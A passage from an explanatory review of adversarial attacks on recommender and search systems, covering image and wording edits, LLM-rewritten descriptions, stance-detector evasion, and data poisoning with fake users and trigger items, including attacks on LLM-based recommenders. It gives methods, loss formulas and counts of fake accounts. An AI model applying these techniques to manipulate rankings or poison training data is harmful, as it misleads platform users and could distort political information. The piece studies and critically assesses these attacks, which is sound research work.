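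The attacker may also lack the platform's encoder. Cohen and colleagues' method and the expert attack both assume that the attacker has it. This is plausible when the platform uses a public model, as many do, but not when it trains its own. Liu and Larson crafted category attacks using AlexNet, an older public network, and found that they had little effect on DVBPR, whose encoder has a different design. The expert attack's 6.5% on DVBPR therefore depends on the attacker having obtained a private encoder.

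The attack is also weaker when the recommender relies much more on user behaviour than on images. In the 2020 study of category attacks, the most effective attack changed the category's share of recommendations by 127% on average for VBPR but by only 8.66% for a factorization machine, a simpler ranker. Still, a small role for images isn't complete protection. In Cohen and colleagues' electronics data, adding images improved VBPR's accuracy by just 2%, compared with 23% for clothing, yet the attack still got a random item into the top 20 in roughly a quarter of attempts.

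### Does the weakness persist in newer systems?

Newer recommenders are often multimodal, combining an item's pictures with its text. *Band Together* (2026) argues that existing defences mostly consider one kind of input at a time and do not address a seller who alters an item's image or description after the model has been trained. Other attacks combine altered images with data poisoning. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) adds fake user interactions, and *VENOMREC* (2026) plants matching reviews and pictures in the training data of recommenders built on language models, so that the two appear consistent.

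Wang and colleagues ran the most informative recent test, because they examined what a creator could do with ordinary editing tools. They trained rankers using two image-and-text encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, on data from a short-video platform with 100,000 users and 19,738 videos. For each of 300 new videos, an automated search left the video itself unchanged but tried cover captions, stickers, colour changes, crops and added hashtags, using 200 queries per target. It kept the combination that ranked best with a chosen audience after simulated compression.

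These visible edits survived, and with SigLIP they raised the average video by 32 percentile points in the ranking. The share of the audience with the video in their top 500 grew from 1.5% to 15.2%. The rise was 34 points with CLIP and 19 points for a ranker that also used viewing behaviour for established videos. Cover text and hashtags contributed most, while improving picture quality alone gained nothing. Adversarial training of the kind that *Band Together* proposes reduced the gain in one ranker from 29 points to about 17, but made its recommendations somewhat worse.

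An edit chosen on a surrogate model instead of the platform's own still gained 24 points, so visible edits seem to transfer between models much better than hidden pixel patterns do.

The edits boosted the video fairly indiscriminately, however. When Wang and colleagues replaced the captions and hashtags with random words, the search still gained about 26 of the 32 points, and the video got almost the same boost among users outside the intended audience. The ranker responded more to the presence of certain kinds of edit than to their meaning. This makes the method poorly suited to reaching a particular group of voters, although it may suit somebody who just wants more viewers.

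A rise of 32 percentile points in this catalogue is about 6,300 places, but a video can climb that far without reaching the few positions people look at. The search also used exact ranking scores, which real creators rarely see, and the setup had no second-stage ranker to re-sort the results.

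## Can altered wording change what gets recommended?

In *Automated News Recommendation in front of Adversarial Examples*, Descampe, Massart and colleagues added one word to a news story and changed the topic assigned to it by a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The story, from the Belgian newspaper Le Soir, described subsidies for breeders whose animals might fall prey to wolves, and the classifier had correctly labelled it national news. When the researchers changed the start of one sentence in the French text from "This new regulation" to "Normally, this new regulation", the classifier labelled the story economic news.

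The classifier was part of a prototype news recommender that gives each article one of seven topic tags, computes a preference score from the tag and the reader's history, and orders the newsfeed by that score. A wrong tag could therefore send a story to the wrong readers. Descampe and colleagues trained and tested several classifiers on more than 5,000 Le Soir articles that journalists had already tagged. The best two agreed with the journalists 85% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common tag.

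### Why one word was enough

"Normally" fooled a simple classifier of a type called Naive Bayes. It estimates from the training articles how often each word occurs in each topic, then treats every word in a new article as a separate piece of evidence. To compare two topics, it multiplies the evidence together:

odds(economy : national) = starting odds × product over all words of P(word | economy) ÷ P(word | national)

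Suppose the odds for an article are 2 to 1 in favour of national news, and "normally" is three times as common in economic stories. Adding the word triples the odds for economy, making them 3 to 2 in its favour. A word with no obvious topic can therefore change how a borderline article is classified if it happens to be more common in one category of the training articles. Descampe and colleagues expect such accidental associations to become rarer as the training data grow, but they suspect that larger networks would pick up other unintended cues, such as the short sentences of sports reporters.

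The researchers found the wolf story by searching for an article that needed very little change. They also tested every article that the classifier had tagged correctly, counting how many words they would have to add or remove to move it to each of the other topics. For half the articles, changing about 6% of the text was enough to reach the nearest topic, and about 15% was enough to reach the farthest. In a 500-word article, that would be 30 and 75 words. Moving a national story to economy took 7.1% on average, so the wolf story was unusually easy, though not unique, since some articles needed changes of less than 1%. The count doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the changes. Readers might miss thirty neutral words scattered through a story but would notice thirty football terms in one about wolves.

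The other good classifier was a small neural network. Descampe and colleagues got it to label the same story as sports by writing that the breeders put a pen "around their field", because "field" is common in sports reports.

These edits fooled a topic classifier. The researchers didn't run the rest of the recommender, so they didn't measure any effect on recommendations or readers, and a topic tag is only one of the things that would affect a story's position. They use the result to argue that making an algorithm transparent isn't enough to make it accountable. Other researchers have attacked recommenders that process the text directly, and measured the change in rank.

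### Searching for words that raise the score

Many newer recommenders pass an item's title or description through a language model and compute the ranking score from the result. Some go further and ask the model directly whether a user who liked certain products would enjoy one with a given title. The attacker's problem is then

maximize over t′ the average of s(u, t′) over users u, subject to sim(t, t′) ≥ τ

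where t is the original text, t′ the altered text, s the ranking score, sim a measure of similarity in meaning (usually between the embeddings of the two texts) and τ a minimum. Attackers usually solve this by trying out replacement words instead of following a gradient.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, did this to four recommenders. Their fullest results are for RecFormer, which represents each item by its text and can rank a whole catalogue. They chose a random 10% of the products in three Amazon datasets, left the model as it was, and edited only the products' titles. The most successful of their methods, TextFooler, works as follows:

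1. It measures how much each word in the title matters to the item's exposure, here its hit ratio at 50.
2. Starting with the word that matters most, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms.
3. It discards replacements that take the title's embedding too far from the original.
4. It keeps the replacement that raises exposure the most and moves on to the next word, until exposure has risen by five percentage points or it runs out of words.

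The table gives the average exposure of the target products.

| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Praise words added at the end | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 to be more attractive | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| Deliberate typos | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

In the sports data, replacing three or four words with synonyms increased the average target item's audience from about 100 to about 550 of the 35,598 users, which is still small.

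Some titles that passed the similarity test were strange. The method turned a toy "Smart Tablet" into a "Canny Table", which would probably puzzle shoppers but raised the toy's exposure from 0.8% to 7.7%. A less noticeable change, from "Healthy Hair Nutrition" to "Healthy Hair Nourishment", raised a conditioner's exposure from 3.2% to 14.4%.

The attack took roughly 90 queries per title, and each query returned the item's exposure among a random tenth of all users, about 3,600 people in the sports data. An ordinary seller can't see that many people's recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues concede that querying a large real system repeatedly would be difficult. An attacker could avoid these queries by developing the edits on a surrogate recommender, but the edits transferred only between recommenders built on the same language model. When they moved edits between RecFormer and the two recommenders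 based on LLaMA, the targeted items did worse than with their original titles in every test.

### Training a model to write descriptions that rank

Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, rewrote whole product descriptions. In their stronger method, the attacker takes a small language model and trains it further with a loss that has two parts:

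L = L_text + λ · Σ max(s_max(u) − s(u, i) + m, 0)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which keeps the writing fluent. The sum over users u and target items i compares the target's score with s_max(u), the highest score that the user gives to any item, and m is a small margin, set at 0.01. If a user's favourite book scores 4.60 and the target 4.20, this pair adds 0.41 to the loss. Once the target leads by the margin, the pair adds nothing, so training focuses on the other users. λ sets the balance between rank and fluency. Oh and colleagues wanted the new description to stay close in meaning to the old one, but they relied on the text loss for this and set no fixed limit.

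On Amazon data covering about 10,000 books, the average rank of the target books in the HybridMF recommender improved from 542.5 to 366.0 when the attacker trained against the real recommender, and to 385.0 with a surrogate. Their share of top-20 places rose about fivefold in both cases. The other three recommenders were harder to manipulate. FDSA, which relies mostly on item identities and little on text, changed the least, from 550.4 to 514.7. In AMR, the average rank improved by about 50 places while the target books' share of the top 20, which is the more useful measure of exposure, fell slightly.

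The rewritten descriptions contained phrases such as "best romance books", and some contained false statements. Oh and colleagues consider the false statements a minor problem for an attacker, whose main aim is a better rank. Such statements would be a bigger problem in news, because they would make the story false.

Five people also picked the most realistic of three descriptions: the original, one by the older language model GPT-2, and one by the paper's method. In 100 comparisons, they chose the method's text 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times, which leaves up to 59 choices for the original. This shows that the method's text is more convincing than GPT-2's, but not that readers can't tell it from the original.

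### Tighter limits and smaller gains

Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*. The attacker may alter at most 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a film's description and must keep its meaning similar. The recommender first retrieves films whose descriptions resemble the user's profile, and a language model then ranks them. To increase the target films' total exposure as much as possible, the attacker uses a language model to add emotional words to their descriptions, borrow phrases from the descriptions of popular films, or both.

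The best-known result is that doing both improved the average rank of unpopular films from 7.00 to 4.67. Other results were much weaker. With an OpenAI model, eight of the nine promotion tests improved the rank, but with Sentence Transformer, an open text encoder, eight of nine made it worse. Nazary and colleagues also ran 18 tests that tried to push popular films down, and only two moved the films down, each by less than a fifth of a place. They claim in the abstract that such edits can significantly promote or demote items, but their data support promotion in only one of the two systems and don't support demotion.

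The 10% limit was an instruction to the language model, so rewrites could exceed it. One of the paper's examples lengthens an 11-word description to 25 words.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume that the attacker knows less. When a platform uses a language model as its recommender, it gives the model a hidden instruction called the system prompt. Earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker could read this prompt or inspect the model. In this attack, the attacker asks another language model to guess prompts that would explain the recommendations, combines and mutates the best guesses, and uses the best resulting prompt to train a small surrogate model. The attacker then rewrites the target item's title in the style of titles that the surrogate often recommends, and adds fake users equal to 2%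 of the number of real ones.

The aim is again to raise the target's hit ratio. For beauty products, a new title had to score at least 0.9 for similarity in meaning to the original and 0.7 for word overlap, which is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of different words in both together. If the attacker replaces one word in a title of ten different words, the overlap is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. Replacing two lowers it to 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, so the attacker could replace only one.

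Zhao and colleagues report that the hit ratio at 10 nearly quadrupled on the beauty data, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. Among 40,226 users, that put the targets in about 16 people's top tens, up from about 4, and the attack used some 800 fake accounts. On book data from Goodreads, the targets reached nobody's top ten before or after the attack. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing five of the least popular items in each catalogue as targets. In the same test, TextFooler, which had multiplied exposure fivefold or more for Zhang and colleagues, did almost nothing by itself and slightly lowered the hit ratio at 10 on the beauty data. The effect of changing a few words seems to depend heavily on the recommender, the item and how closely the attacker can tune the words to the real system.

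### News stories

Most of these tests promoted shampoo, toys or novels, but Zhang and colleagues ran one on news, using RecFormer and the public MIND dataset. Synonym swaps raised the average exposure of the target stories from 0.72% to 4.56%, a larger relative gain than for products on the same version of the model. They warn that attackers could use this to spread fake or biased news. In a headline, a near-synonym can change what the story claims. For example, "accused" and "charged" have similar embeddings but different legal meanings. A rule that allows harmless edits to product titles may therefore allow misleading edits to headlines.

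LANCE, a 2025 attack on news recommenders, uses a language model to rewrite news in various tones, keeps the rewrites that rank higher than the originals, and trains a second model on them. Neutral and negative rewrites rose more in the rankings than positive ones. An attacker promoting a political story might therefore have a reason to make it more negative, which would also change what readers take from it.

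### Posts that hide their stance from software

He, Tang and Chen (2026), in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, attack software that detects a post's stance (for, against or neutral) on a topic such as abortion. They believe that platforms use stance to show people posts they already agree with, and they say they want to give writers a way out of these "information cocoons". But a propagandist could use the same method to reach opponents.

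ContentFuzz is based on fuzzing, a way of testing programs by feeding them many varied inputs. A language model writes five versions of a post that are supposed to keep its meaning. The stance detector labels each version and gives a confidence score. If a version's label differs from the original post's, the tool stops. Otherwise it keeps the versions that lowered the detector's confidence and rewrites the most promising one. With the RoBERTa detector and a set of English tweets, half of the successful rewrites took two rounds or fewer.

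ContentFuzz changed the label on 41% to 91% of the posts that the detectors had originally labelled correctly, depending on the detector and the dataset. On the English posts, the rates were lowest for COLA, a detector in which several language models with different expert roles debate the post, but He and colleagues tested it on only 100 posts per dataset.

Whether the rewrites mean the same to people is less certain. The researchers checked this mostly with other software, which judged whether each version of a post followed from the other. Contradictions were rare, at about 1% or less in every dataset. But for tweets, the original followed from the rewrite only 67% of the time, so about a third of the rewrites had probably lost or blurred something. A vaguer post is easier to mislabel and may also be less persuasive.

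He and colleagues call stance detection a core signal in recommenders, but they didn't test a recommender or a live platform. If a platform does use stance labels this way, a wrong label would redirect a post much as "Normally" might have redirected the wolf story. The post would reach people who disagree with it, and if they scroll past, the recommender would learn to show it less, so the wrong label wouldn't necessarily promote the post. The method also requires access to the detector's confidence, which a platform has no reason to reveal.

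### Pushing one side up the search results

A neural search ranker has much the same weakness as a text-based recommender. It scores each page against a query, and an attacker can reword a page to raise its score. Attackers without access to the ranker can train a surrogate model on the order of the search engine's results, then swap words in the page until the surrogate ranks it higher.

Attacking a search ranking is easier in one respect than attacking a feed. People who type the same query get much the same ranking, unless the search engine personalizes its results heavily, so the attacker needs to succeed only once per query. In a feed, an edit that raises an item's score for one user may lower it for another, as happened with the altered photos.

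To push a stance, an attacker would reword many pages that support it. Suppose the first ten results for the query "should schools ban phones" are evenly split. If the attacker raises three pages in favour of a ban from just below tenth place, and they displace three pages against it, the split becomes eight to two. Each page has to climb only a few places, whereas an obscure product has to climb hundreds or thousands. But the attacker must control pages that already rank just below the top ten. Commercial search engines also weigh links and site reputation, which rewording a page doesn't change.

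### Misleading the model or pleasing the reader

A headline such as "You won't believe what this senator said" may rank well because people do click on it. Let p be the share of people who would click on an item if they saw it, and p̂ the share that the recommender predicts. An adversarial edit exploits an error in the model to raise p̂ without raising p. Clickbait raises p, and p̂ rises with it because the model has correctly learned what people click on. Clickbait exploits the decision to rank by clicks, so a more accurate model would rank it highly more reliably.

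The experiments suggest that text can raise p̂ without being written to appeal to readers. Adding words like "amazing" and "perfect" to product titles didn't raise average exposure in any of Zhang and colleagues' three datasets. When they asked GPT-3.5 for more attractive titles, exposure rose by between 4% and 27%. After they trained RecFormer further on each dataset, the effect of the GPT-3.5 titles ranged from a 1% rise to an 18% fall, while synonym swaps still roughly quadrupled exposure. Oh and colleagues' results are similar. GPT-4's unaided rewrites of book descriptions worsened the average rank in HybridMF from 542.5 to 579.4, though its rewrites for electronics and films helped. A small model that they trained only to write fluent book descriptions also made the rank slightly worse. The rank improved when they added the ranking part of the loss.

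None of these researchers measured p, because their experiments had no users to click. Some of the edits probably raised both numbers, since mentioning "best romance books" in a description might appeal to shoppers as well as influence the recommender. Others, like the "Canny Table", must have lowered p.

The gain from altered wording is likely to last longer if the wording attracts real clicks than if it only raises the recommender's prediction. Suppose a recommender predicts a 6% click rate for an altered item whose true rate is 2%. After 1,000 people have seen the item, it has 20 clicks instead of the predicted 60, and a system that keeps learning from clicks will lower its score. A clickbait item with a true rate of 6% gets its 60 clicks and keeps its score, even if readers regret clicking. In the tests of title and description edits, the recommender never received new clicks from real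 people after the attack, so the tests measured only the initial gain. For a product that stays on sale for years, the correction would probably come early enough to limit the gain. A news story may lose most of its audience within a day or two, possibly before the recommender has enough clicks to correct its prediction.

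## How do fake users and fake clicks mislead a recommender?

A recommender learns from records of who clicked, bought or rated what, and a fake account leaves the same kind of record as a person. An attacker with fake accounts can therefore add false clicks to an item without owning or editing it. An altered headline tends to lose its advantage once enough real readers have ignored it, but false clicks can offset that loss.

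### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering uses a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each filled cell holds a rating, or a 1 for a click or purchase. Most cells are empty, and the recommender predicts their values. In one public set of Amazon book reviews, with 21,965 users and 20,679 books, only about one cell in 2,600 is filled.

A user-based system looks for rows that resemble the user's own and recommends what those people liked. An item-based system compares columns, and recommends items whose audience overlaps with that of items the user already liked. Matrix factorization, the most widely used traditional method according to Huang and colleagues, learns an embedding for every user and every item so that their dot products reproduce the known ratings:

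minimize Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ (Σ|p_u|² + Σ|q_i|²)

Here r_ui is the rating that user u gave item i, p_u and q_i are their embeddings, and the first sum runs over the filled cells. λ sets the strength of a penalty on large embedding values, which keeps the system from fitting every quirk in the data. The system predicts an empty cell by taking the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings. A common way to find the embeddings is alternating minimization, which holds the item embeddings fixed and solves for the user embeddings, then does the reverse, and repeats.

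All these methods let one user's behaviour affect what others see, so a fake user's behaviour does too.

### Hand-made fake profiles

The oldest attack is shilling, named after the shill, a seller's accomplice who poses as a customer. Each fake account gives the target item the top rating and also rates other items, called fillers, to resemble a real user. Suppose a real user gave two crime films a 5 and a 4. If a fake account gives them the same ratings, a user-based system sees the two accounts as a close match and treats the fake account's 5 for the target as a rating from someone with similar taste.

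An attacker usually wants fake accounts to match many people at once, and researchers have devised simple recipes for this. A random attack picks the filler items by chance. A bandwagon attack includes some very popular items so that each fake account overlaps with more real users. A segment attack picks items that a particular audience likes, which would suit an attempt to reach one group of voters. To demote an item, the accounts give it the lowest rating. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces these recipes to papers published between 2004 and 2007.

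The recipes are the same whichever algorithm the platform runs, and their effect is modest. Huang and colleagues tried two of them on NeuMF, a neural recommender, with film ratings from 943 real users and 47 fake ones. The average target's hit ratio at 10 rose from 0.25% to 0.78% with random fillers and to 0.81% with the bandwagon recipe. When the researchers stopped requiring every fake account to rate the target, neither recipe had any effect, so nearly all the gain had come from the extra ratings for the target itself.

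### How a fake rating moves an embedding

Matrix factorization shows why a few ratings can be enough. Suppose that each embedding is a single number and that the user embeddings are fixed for the moment. The item embedding that minimizes the formula above is then

q = Σ p_u r_u ÷ (λ + Σ p_u²)

where the sums run over the users who rated the item. Let λ be 1, and let four real users with embedding 1 each rate the target 1 out of 5. Then q = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which is also the predicted rating for another user like them. Five fake users with the same embedding and a rating of 5 raise q to 29 ÷ 10 = 2.9. If 400 real users had rated the target 1, the same five fakes would raise it only from 1.00 to 1.05. An obscure item is therefore much easier to move than a well-known one.

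In the other half of each round, the recommender computes each fake user's embedding from the items that user rated, so the attacker's choice of fillers determines the direction in which the fakes pull the target. Promoting an item to people with one taste can demote it for people with the opposite taste. In the example, the fakes raise the prediction for users with embedding 1 but lower it from −0.8 to −2.9 for users with embedding −1.

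Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, calculated the fake ratings instead of following the recipes. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, and looks for the fake ratings that best achieve a stated goal while keeping the accounts' behaviour close to normal. This is feasible because each half-round of alternating minimization has a formula like the one above. The attacker can differentiate it to find how a small change in one fake rating would change the item embeddings, and then adjust the ratings step by step. Li and colleagues admit that complete knowledge seems an extreme assumption, but defend it as a test against highly motivated attackers.

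The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes three goals for attacks on recommenders. An availability attack maximizes the total change in predictions for items that users haven't rated, which makes the recommender useless. An integrity attack changes the predictions for chosen items, which would suit an attacker who wants to spread a message. The third goal is a weighted combination of the first two.

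A high predicted rating doesn't guarantee an item a place in a user's top ten, however. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), by Fang, Gong and Liu, targets the recommendation lists instead of the predicted ratings. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record counted slightly more, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model for each candidate rating. The researchers report that their attacks outperformed earlier ones.

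### Fake users that a network invents

Real people don't rate films at random, so hand-made fake profiles can look odd. Christakopoulou and Banerjee generated more realistic ones with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake samples while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. They laid out each user's ratings as an image of 34 by 109 pixels, one for each of 3,706 films, so that they could use a network design made for images. After training, the fake ratings had nearly the same distribution as the real ones.

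They then adjusted 64 of these profiles towards a goal. They had no formula for the gradient, so they estimated it by changing the fake ratings slightly in a chosen direction, refitting the recommender for a few rounds and checking how far the target's score had moved. This method requires the attacker to know the recommender's algorithm and have the data.

In most of their tests, the researchers tried to push films down. In 53 of 55 cases, the fake users removed a person's top recommendation from that person's top ten. Lowering a film's average predicted score among everyone who hadn't rated it was much harder. They aimed for a drop of one point but achieved it for only 6 of 29 films. For another 6, the average didn't fall at all.

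The opposite-taste effect probably explains much of this. In one test, the attack targeted the person whom the recommender expected to like *The Joy Luck Club* most. It lowered the film's predicted score by 8 points on average for the five people expected to like it most and raised it by almost 6 for the five expected to like it least. The average over everyone fell by just 0.48. Shifts of 8 points on a five-point scale suggest that this recommender was unusually fragile. In later tests, Christakopoulou and Banerjee used a stronger penalty λ and attacked whole groups of films, lowering a group's average predicted score by at most 10.9%.

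### The nested problem

Poisoning is a nested problem because the effect of the fake data depends on how the recommender trains on it. Huang and colleagues look for the fake users that maximize the target item's hit ratio after training. The attacker can add only a limited number of fake users, and in most tests each one rates the target item and 30 others.

Finding an exact solution is infeasible, because there are about 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 30 fillers from 1,682 films and the attacker would have to retrain the recommender to evaluate each one. Gradients don't help directly, because ratings are whole numbers and the hit ratio stays flat until the target enters somebody's top ten, then jumps. Two training runs of a neural network on the same data also give somewhat different results, so Huang and colleagues had to average 30 runs to measure the effect of an attack.

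They first replaced the hit ratio with a smooth loss for each user:

ℓ_u = max( log ŷ_10 − log ŷ_t , −κ )

Here ŷ_10 is the score of the last item in the user's top ten and ŷ_t is the target's score. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1, and it falls as the gap narrows. κ is a safety margin. Once the target leads by that margin, raising its score further doesn't reduce the loss for that user, so the attack concentrates on other users.

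They avoided the repeated retraining with a surrogate, which they call a poison model:

1. The attacker adds one fake user who gives the target the top rating, and trains the surrogate normally on the real and fake data.
2. The attacker trains it further with the smooth loss added, so that it comes to resemble the recommender as it would look after a successful attack.
3. The surrogate predicts which items this fake user would like best, and the attacker uses the top 30 as fillers.
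4. The attacker makes those items slightly less likely to serve as fillers again, so that the fakes don't all look alike, and starts on the next fake user.

Step 3 relies on a trained recommender giving high scores to items its users have rated. A model that already recommends the target widely should therefore give high scores to the ratings that would have produced that model. This is a heuristic and does not guarantee the best possible profiles.

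The table shows the results for randomly chosen targets when the number of fake users was 5% of the number of real users. The last column shows how many more people had the target in their top ten after the optimized attack.

| Data | Real users | Fake users | Hit ratio before | After, random fillers | After, optimized fillers | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 943 | 47 | 0.25% | 0.78% | 1.51% | 12 |
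| Last.fm (music) | 701 | 35 | 0.24% | 2.16% | 2.43% | 15 |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 6,040 | 302 | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.99% | 50 |

Huang and colleagues correctly describe the music result as a ninefold increase, but choosing the fillers at random achieved most of it. In every row, the attack also used two to six times as many fake accounts as the number of people it gained. The optimized method had a clearer advantage with unpopular targets. On MovieLens-100K, it raised their hit ratio from zero to 2.06%, compared with 0.33% for the best rival, but this was still a gain of only 19 people from 47 fake accounts.

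The attack didn't need complete knowledge. With only 30% of the ratings on MovieLens-1M, it reached 0.92%, compared with 0.99% with all of them. It also transferred to networks with a different number of layers, but this is a mild test because the surrogate had the same general design and training data.

### A "people also viewed" list

Many sites show a list of items that people viewed together with the one on the page. The simplest version counts co-views, the number of users who viewed both items, and lists the items with the highest counts. An attacker doesn't need a surrogate model to calculate how many fake accounts would get a target item onto the list. If the last item on the list has 100 co-views and the target has 20, the target needs 101 to overtake it, so 81 fake accounts that each view both pages are enough. Yang, Gong and Cai tried attacks of this kind on live sites in 2017.

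A raw count favours items that everyone views anyway, so a designer may divide it by the candidate's popularity. Suppose that the last listed item has 2,000 views in total, which gives it a score of 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05, and that the target has 1,000 views. Each fake account adds one to the target's co-views and one to its views, so the attacker needs the smallest x for which

(20 + x) ÷ (1,000 + x) > 0.05

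The attacker would need 32, or 1,032 if the target had 20,000 views instead. Some systems divide by the square root of the views, which falls between the two.

| How the site scores a candidate | Fake co-views needed, target with 1,000 views | Target with 20,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Co-views | 81 | 81 |
| Co-views ÷ √views | 53 | 299 |
| Co-views ÷ views | 32 | 1,032 |

Dividing by popularity means that an attacker needs fewer fake co-views to promote an obscure item and more to promote a famous one. A brand-new page needs only one, since 1 ÷ 1 is far above 0.05. A site can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of co-views, and the attacker then has to fake at least that many.

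The number of fake clicks an attacker needs also depends on the page where the list appears. A popular page has more visitors, but the items on its list have higher counts, so displacing them takes more fake clicks.

### Promoting an item through another one

IndirectAD uses the same kind of link between items to attack recommenders that learn embeddings. A target that doesn't suit an audience is hard to promote directly, so the attacker picks a trigger item that the audience would accept. The fake accounts interact with both items, the recommender learns that the two go together, and the target moves up the rankings when the trigger does.

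To choose the trigger, Mao and colleagues train a surrogate model on half the data, apply one round of optimization to each candidate, and keep the one that responds best. They then adjust the rest of the fake profiles by projected gradient descent, with a loss that gives equal weight to promoting the trigger and the target.

Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of all users, but Mao and colleagues tested 0.1% and 0.05%. On the Amazon book data, 0.1% of the users in the attacker's half came to 10 accounts. In their best-known result, these accounts raised the target's hit ratio at 20 from zero to 1.14% among a cluster of users with similar reading habits, while an earlier attack with the same number of accounts did not raise it at all. When the audience was a random third of all users, the hit ratio reached 0.40%, or about 29 people, which is about three per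 account. That is far better than in Huang and colleagues' tests, although the list was twice as long and the data were different.

With five accounts and the random audience, the hit ratio was 0.01% on the same recommender, though it reached 0.33% on another. Even a successful attack did not affect most people's recommendations. In one test on the book data, the target's average position after the attack was about 20,340th out of 20,679. It entered the top 20 for a few users but stayed near the bottom for nearly everyone else.

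The smallest gains may also be noise. On MovieLens-1M, a 0.05% attack used a single fake account, and the main recommender's hit ratio rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. But without any attack, the same recommender's hit ratio was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in the other, a larger difference than the attack's apparent effect.

### Adding clicks to real people's histories

An attacker can also add items to the histories of real users instead of creating accounts. Huang and colleagues mention one route, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send clicks to another site where the visitor is logged in. They consider it hard to do on a large scale.

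Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, tried to make such additions look natural. They attacked sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the previous ones. The attacker first submits invented histories to the recommender and trains a surrogate to reproduce the lists it returns, with more weight on the top positions. On MovieLens-1M, the best surrogate shared about 76% of its top ten with the original. The attacker then chooses which items to add by combining the surrogate's gradient with a record of which items people have consumed together with the target.

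One attack altered the histories of 60 MovieLens-1M users, about 1% of the total, by adding 10 items to each. In its best setting on that dataset, it raised the target's hit rate by about 2.4% more than the strongest earlier method. The improvement is small, so the main claim is that the attack is harder to notice.

In the one case the researchers show in detail, there is little evidence that people or software would miss the fake additions. The films added to that user's history include the target film twice, two other films twice each, and a Jungle Book sequel next to a horror sequel. The rival method repeated the target three times.

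### Recommenders that write item codes

A newer kind of recommender gives each item a short code made of a few symbols. A language model then generates the next item's code from the codes in the user's history, rather than scoring items one by one. Major short-video platforms already use such systems. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, poisoned some recommenders of this kind by adding fake histories to the training data.

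The attack worked when the added histories had a popular trigger item just before the target, because the model learned to output the target's code after the trigger's. Histories that ended in the target without a trigger before it had almost no effect. AlignPoison improves on the attack by choosing which items come before the trigger. The attacker submits short histories to the recommender and looks for ones that contain commonly recommended items and already lead it to suggest the trigger. These should resemble the histories of real users who reach the trigger.

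The table gives the increase in the target's hit ratio at 10, in percentage points, when 0.5% of the training histories were fake.

| Data | Random items, then the target | Random items, trigger, then the target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Office products | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Short videos | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the fractions of a percent in the other experiments, because Zhang, Duan and colleagues counted only histories that ended with the trigger, which is when the attack is meant to work. In the short-video data, each trigger made up roughly 1% of the training interactions. If about 1% of users have just watched the trigger, a gain of 23 points among them is a gain of about 0.2 points among all users, much like IndirectAD's. The overall gain would grow if more people watched the trigger,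 and a well-chosen trigger would at least reach a relevant audience.

Carefully choosing the preceding items mattered less in some tests. With 1% fake histories on office products, AlignPoison gained 33.9 points, while random items followed by the trigger gained 33.5. Doubling the fake share on the short-video data didn't increase AlignPoison's gain. Defenders would therefore benefit from examining the link between trigger and target, which accounts for most of the effect.

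### What the experiments leave out

Most of these datasets are far smaller than a real platform's. Those in Huang's and Mao's tests have between 701 and about 32,000 users. Researchers also tend to remove users and items with few interactions before testing. This excludes most new items, which an attacker might most want to promote.

It isn't clear how the number of fake accounts an attacker needs grows with the size of the platform. Mao and colleagues point out that on a platform with a million users, a share of 1% means 10,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. But a share of all users may be the wrong measure. In the co-view example, the attacker needs 81 accounts whether the site has a thousand users or a billion, because only the counts on one page matter. Huang and colleagues' results suggest instead that larger platforms take more accounts. At the same share of 5%, the hit ratio rose about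 sixfold on both film datasets, which took 47 accounts on the smaller and 302 on the larger. Two datasets aren't enough to tell, and a useful experiment would hold the number of fake accounts fixed while the platform grew.

The attackers in these tests also know a lot. Mao's surrogate trains on half of the recommender's dataset, and the researchers expect weaker results for an attacker with data only from an unrelated site. AlignPoison needs a recommender that returns a list for any history the attacker submits. A shop or a social network normally shows recommendations only to a logged-in account with its own history, so each query would take time and clicks.

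The tests also left out most of the defences that a real platform has. Some researchers tried detectors on their fake profiles. Huang and colleagues used one to remove suspected fakes before training the recommender, but in one case it missed about 30% of the fake profiles. That detector looked only at ratings, while a platform can also limit account creation and check phone numbers, devices and timing. Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

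None of the tests used political posts. News would also be harder to manipulate because it loses readers quickly, and poisoned data have no effect until the recommender has trained on them. If a platform retrained its model once a week, fake users promoting a story might change the rankings only after most readers had lost interest. Fake clicks that feed a live counter, such as a co-view list or a trending score, would affect recommendations much sooner.

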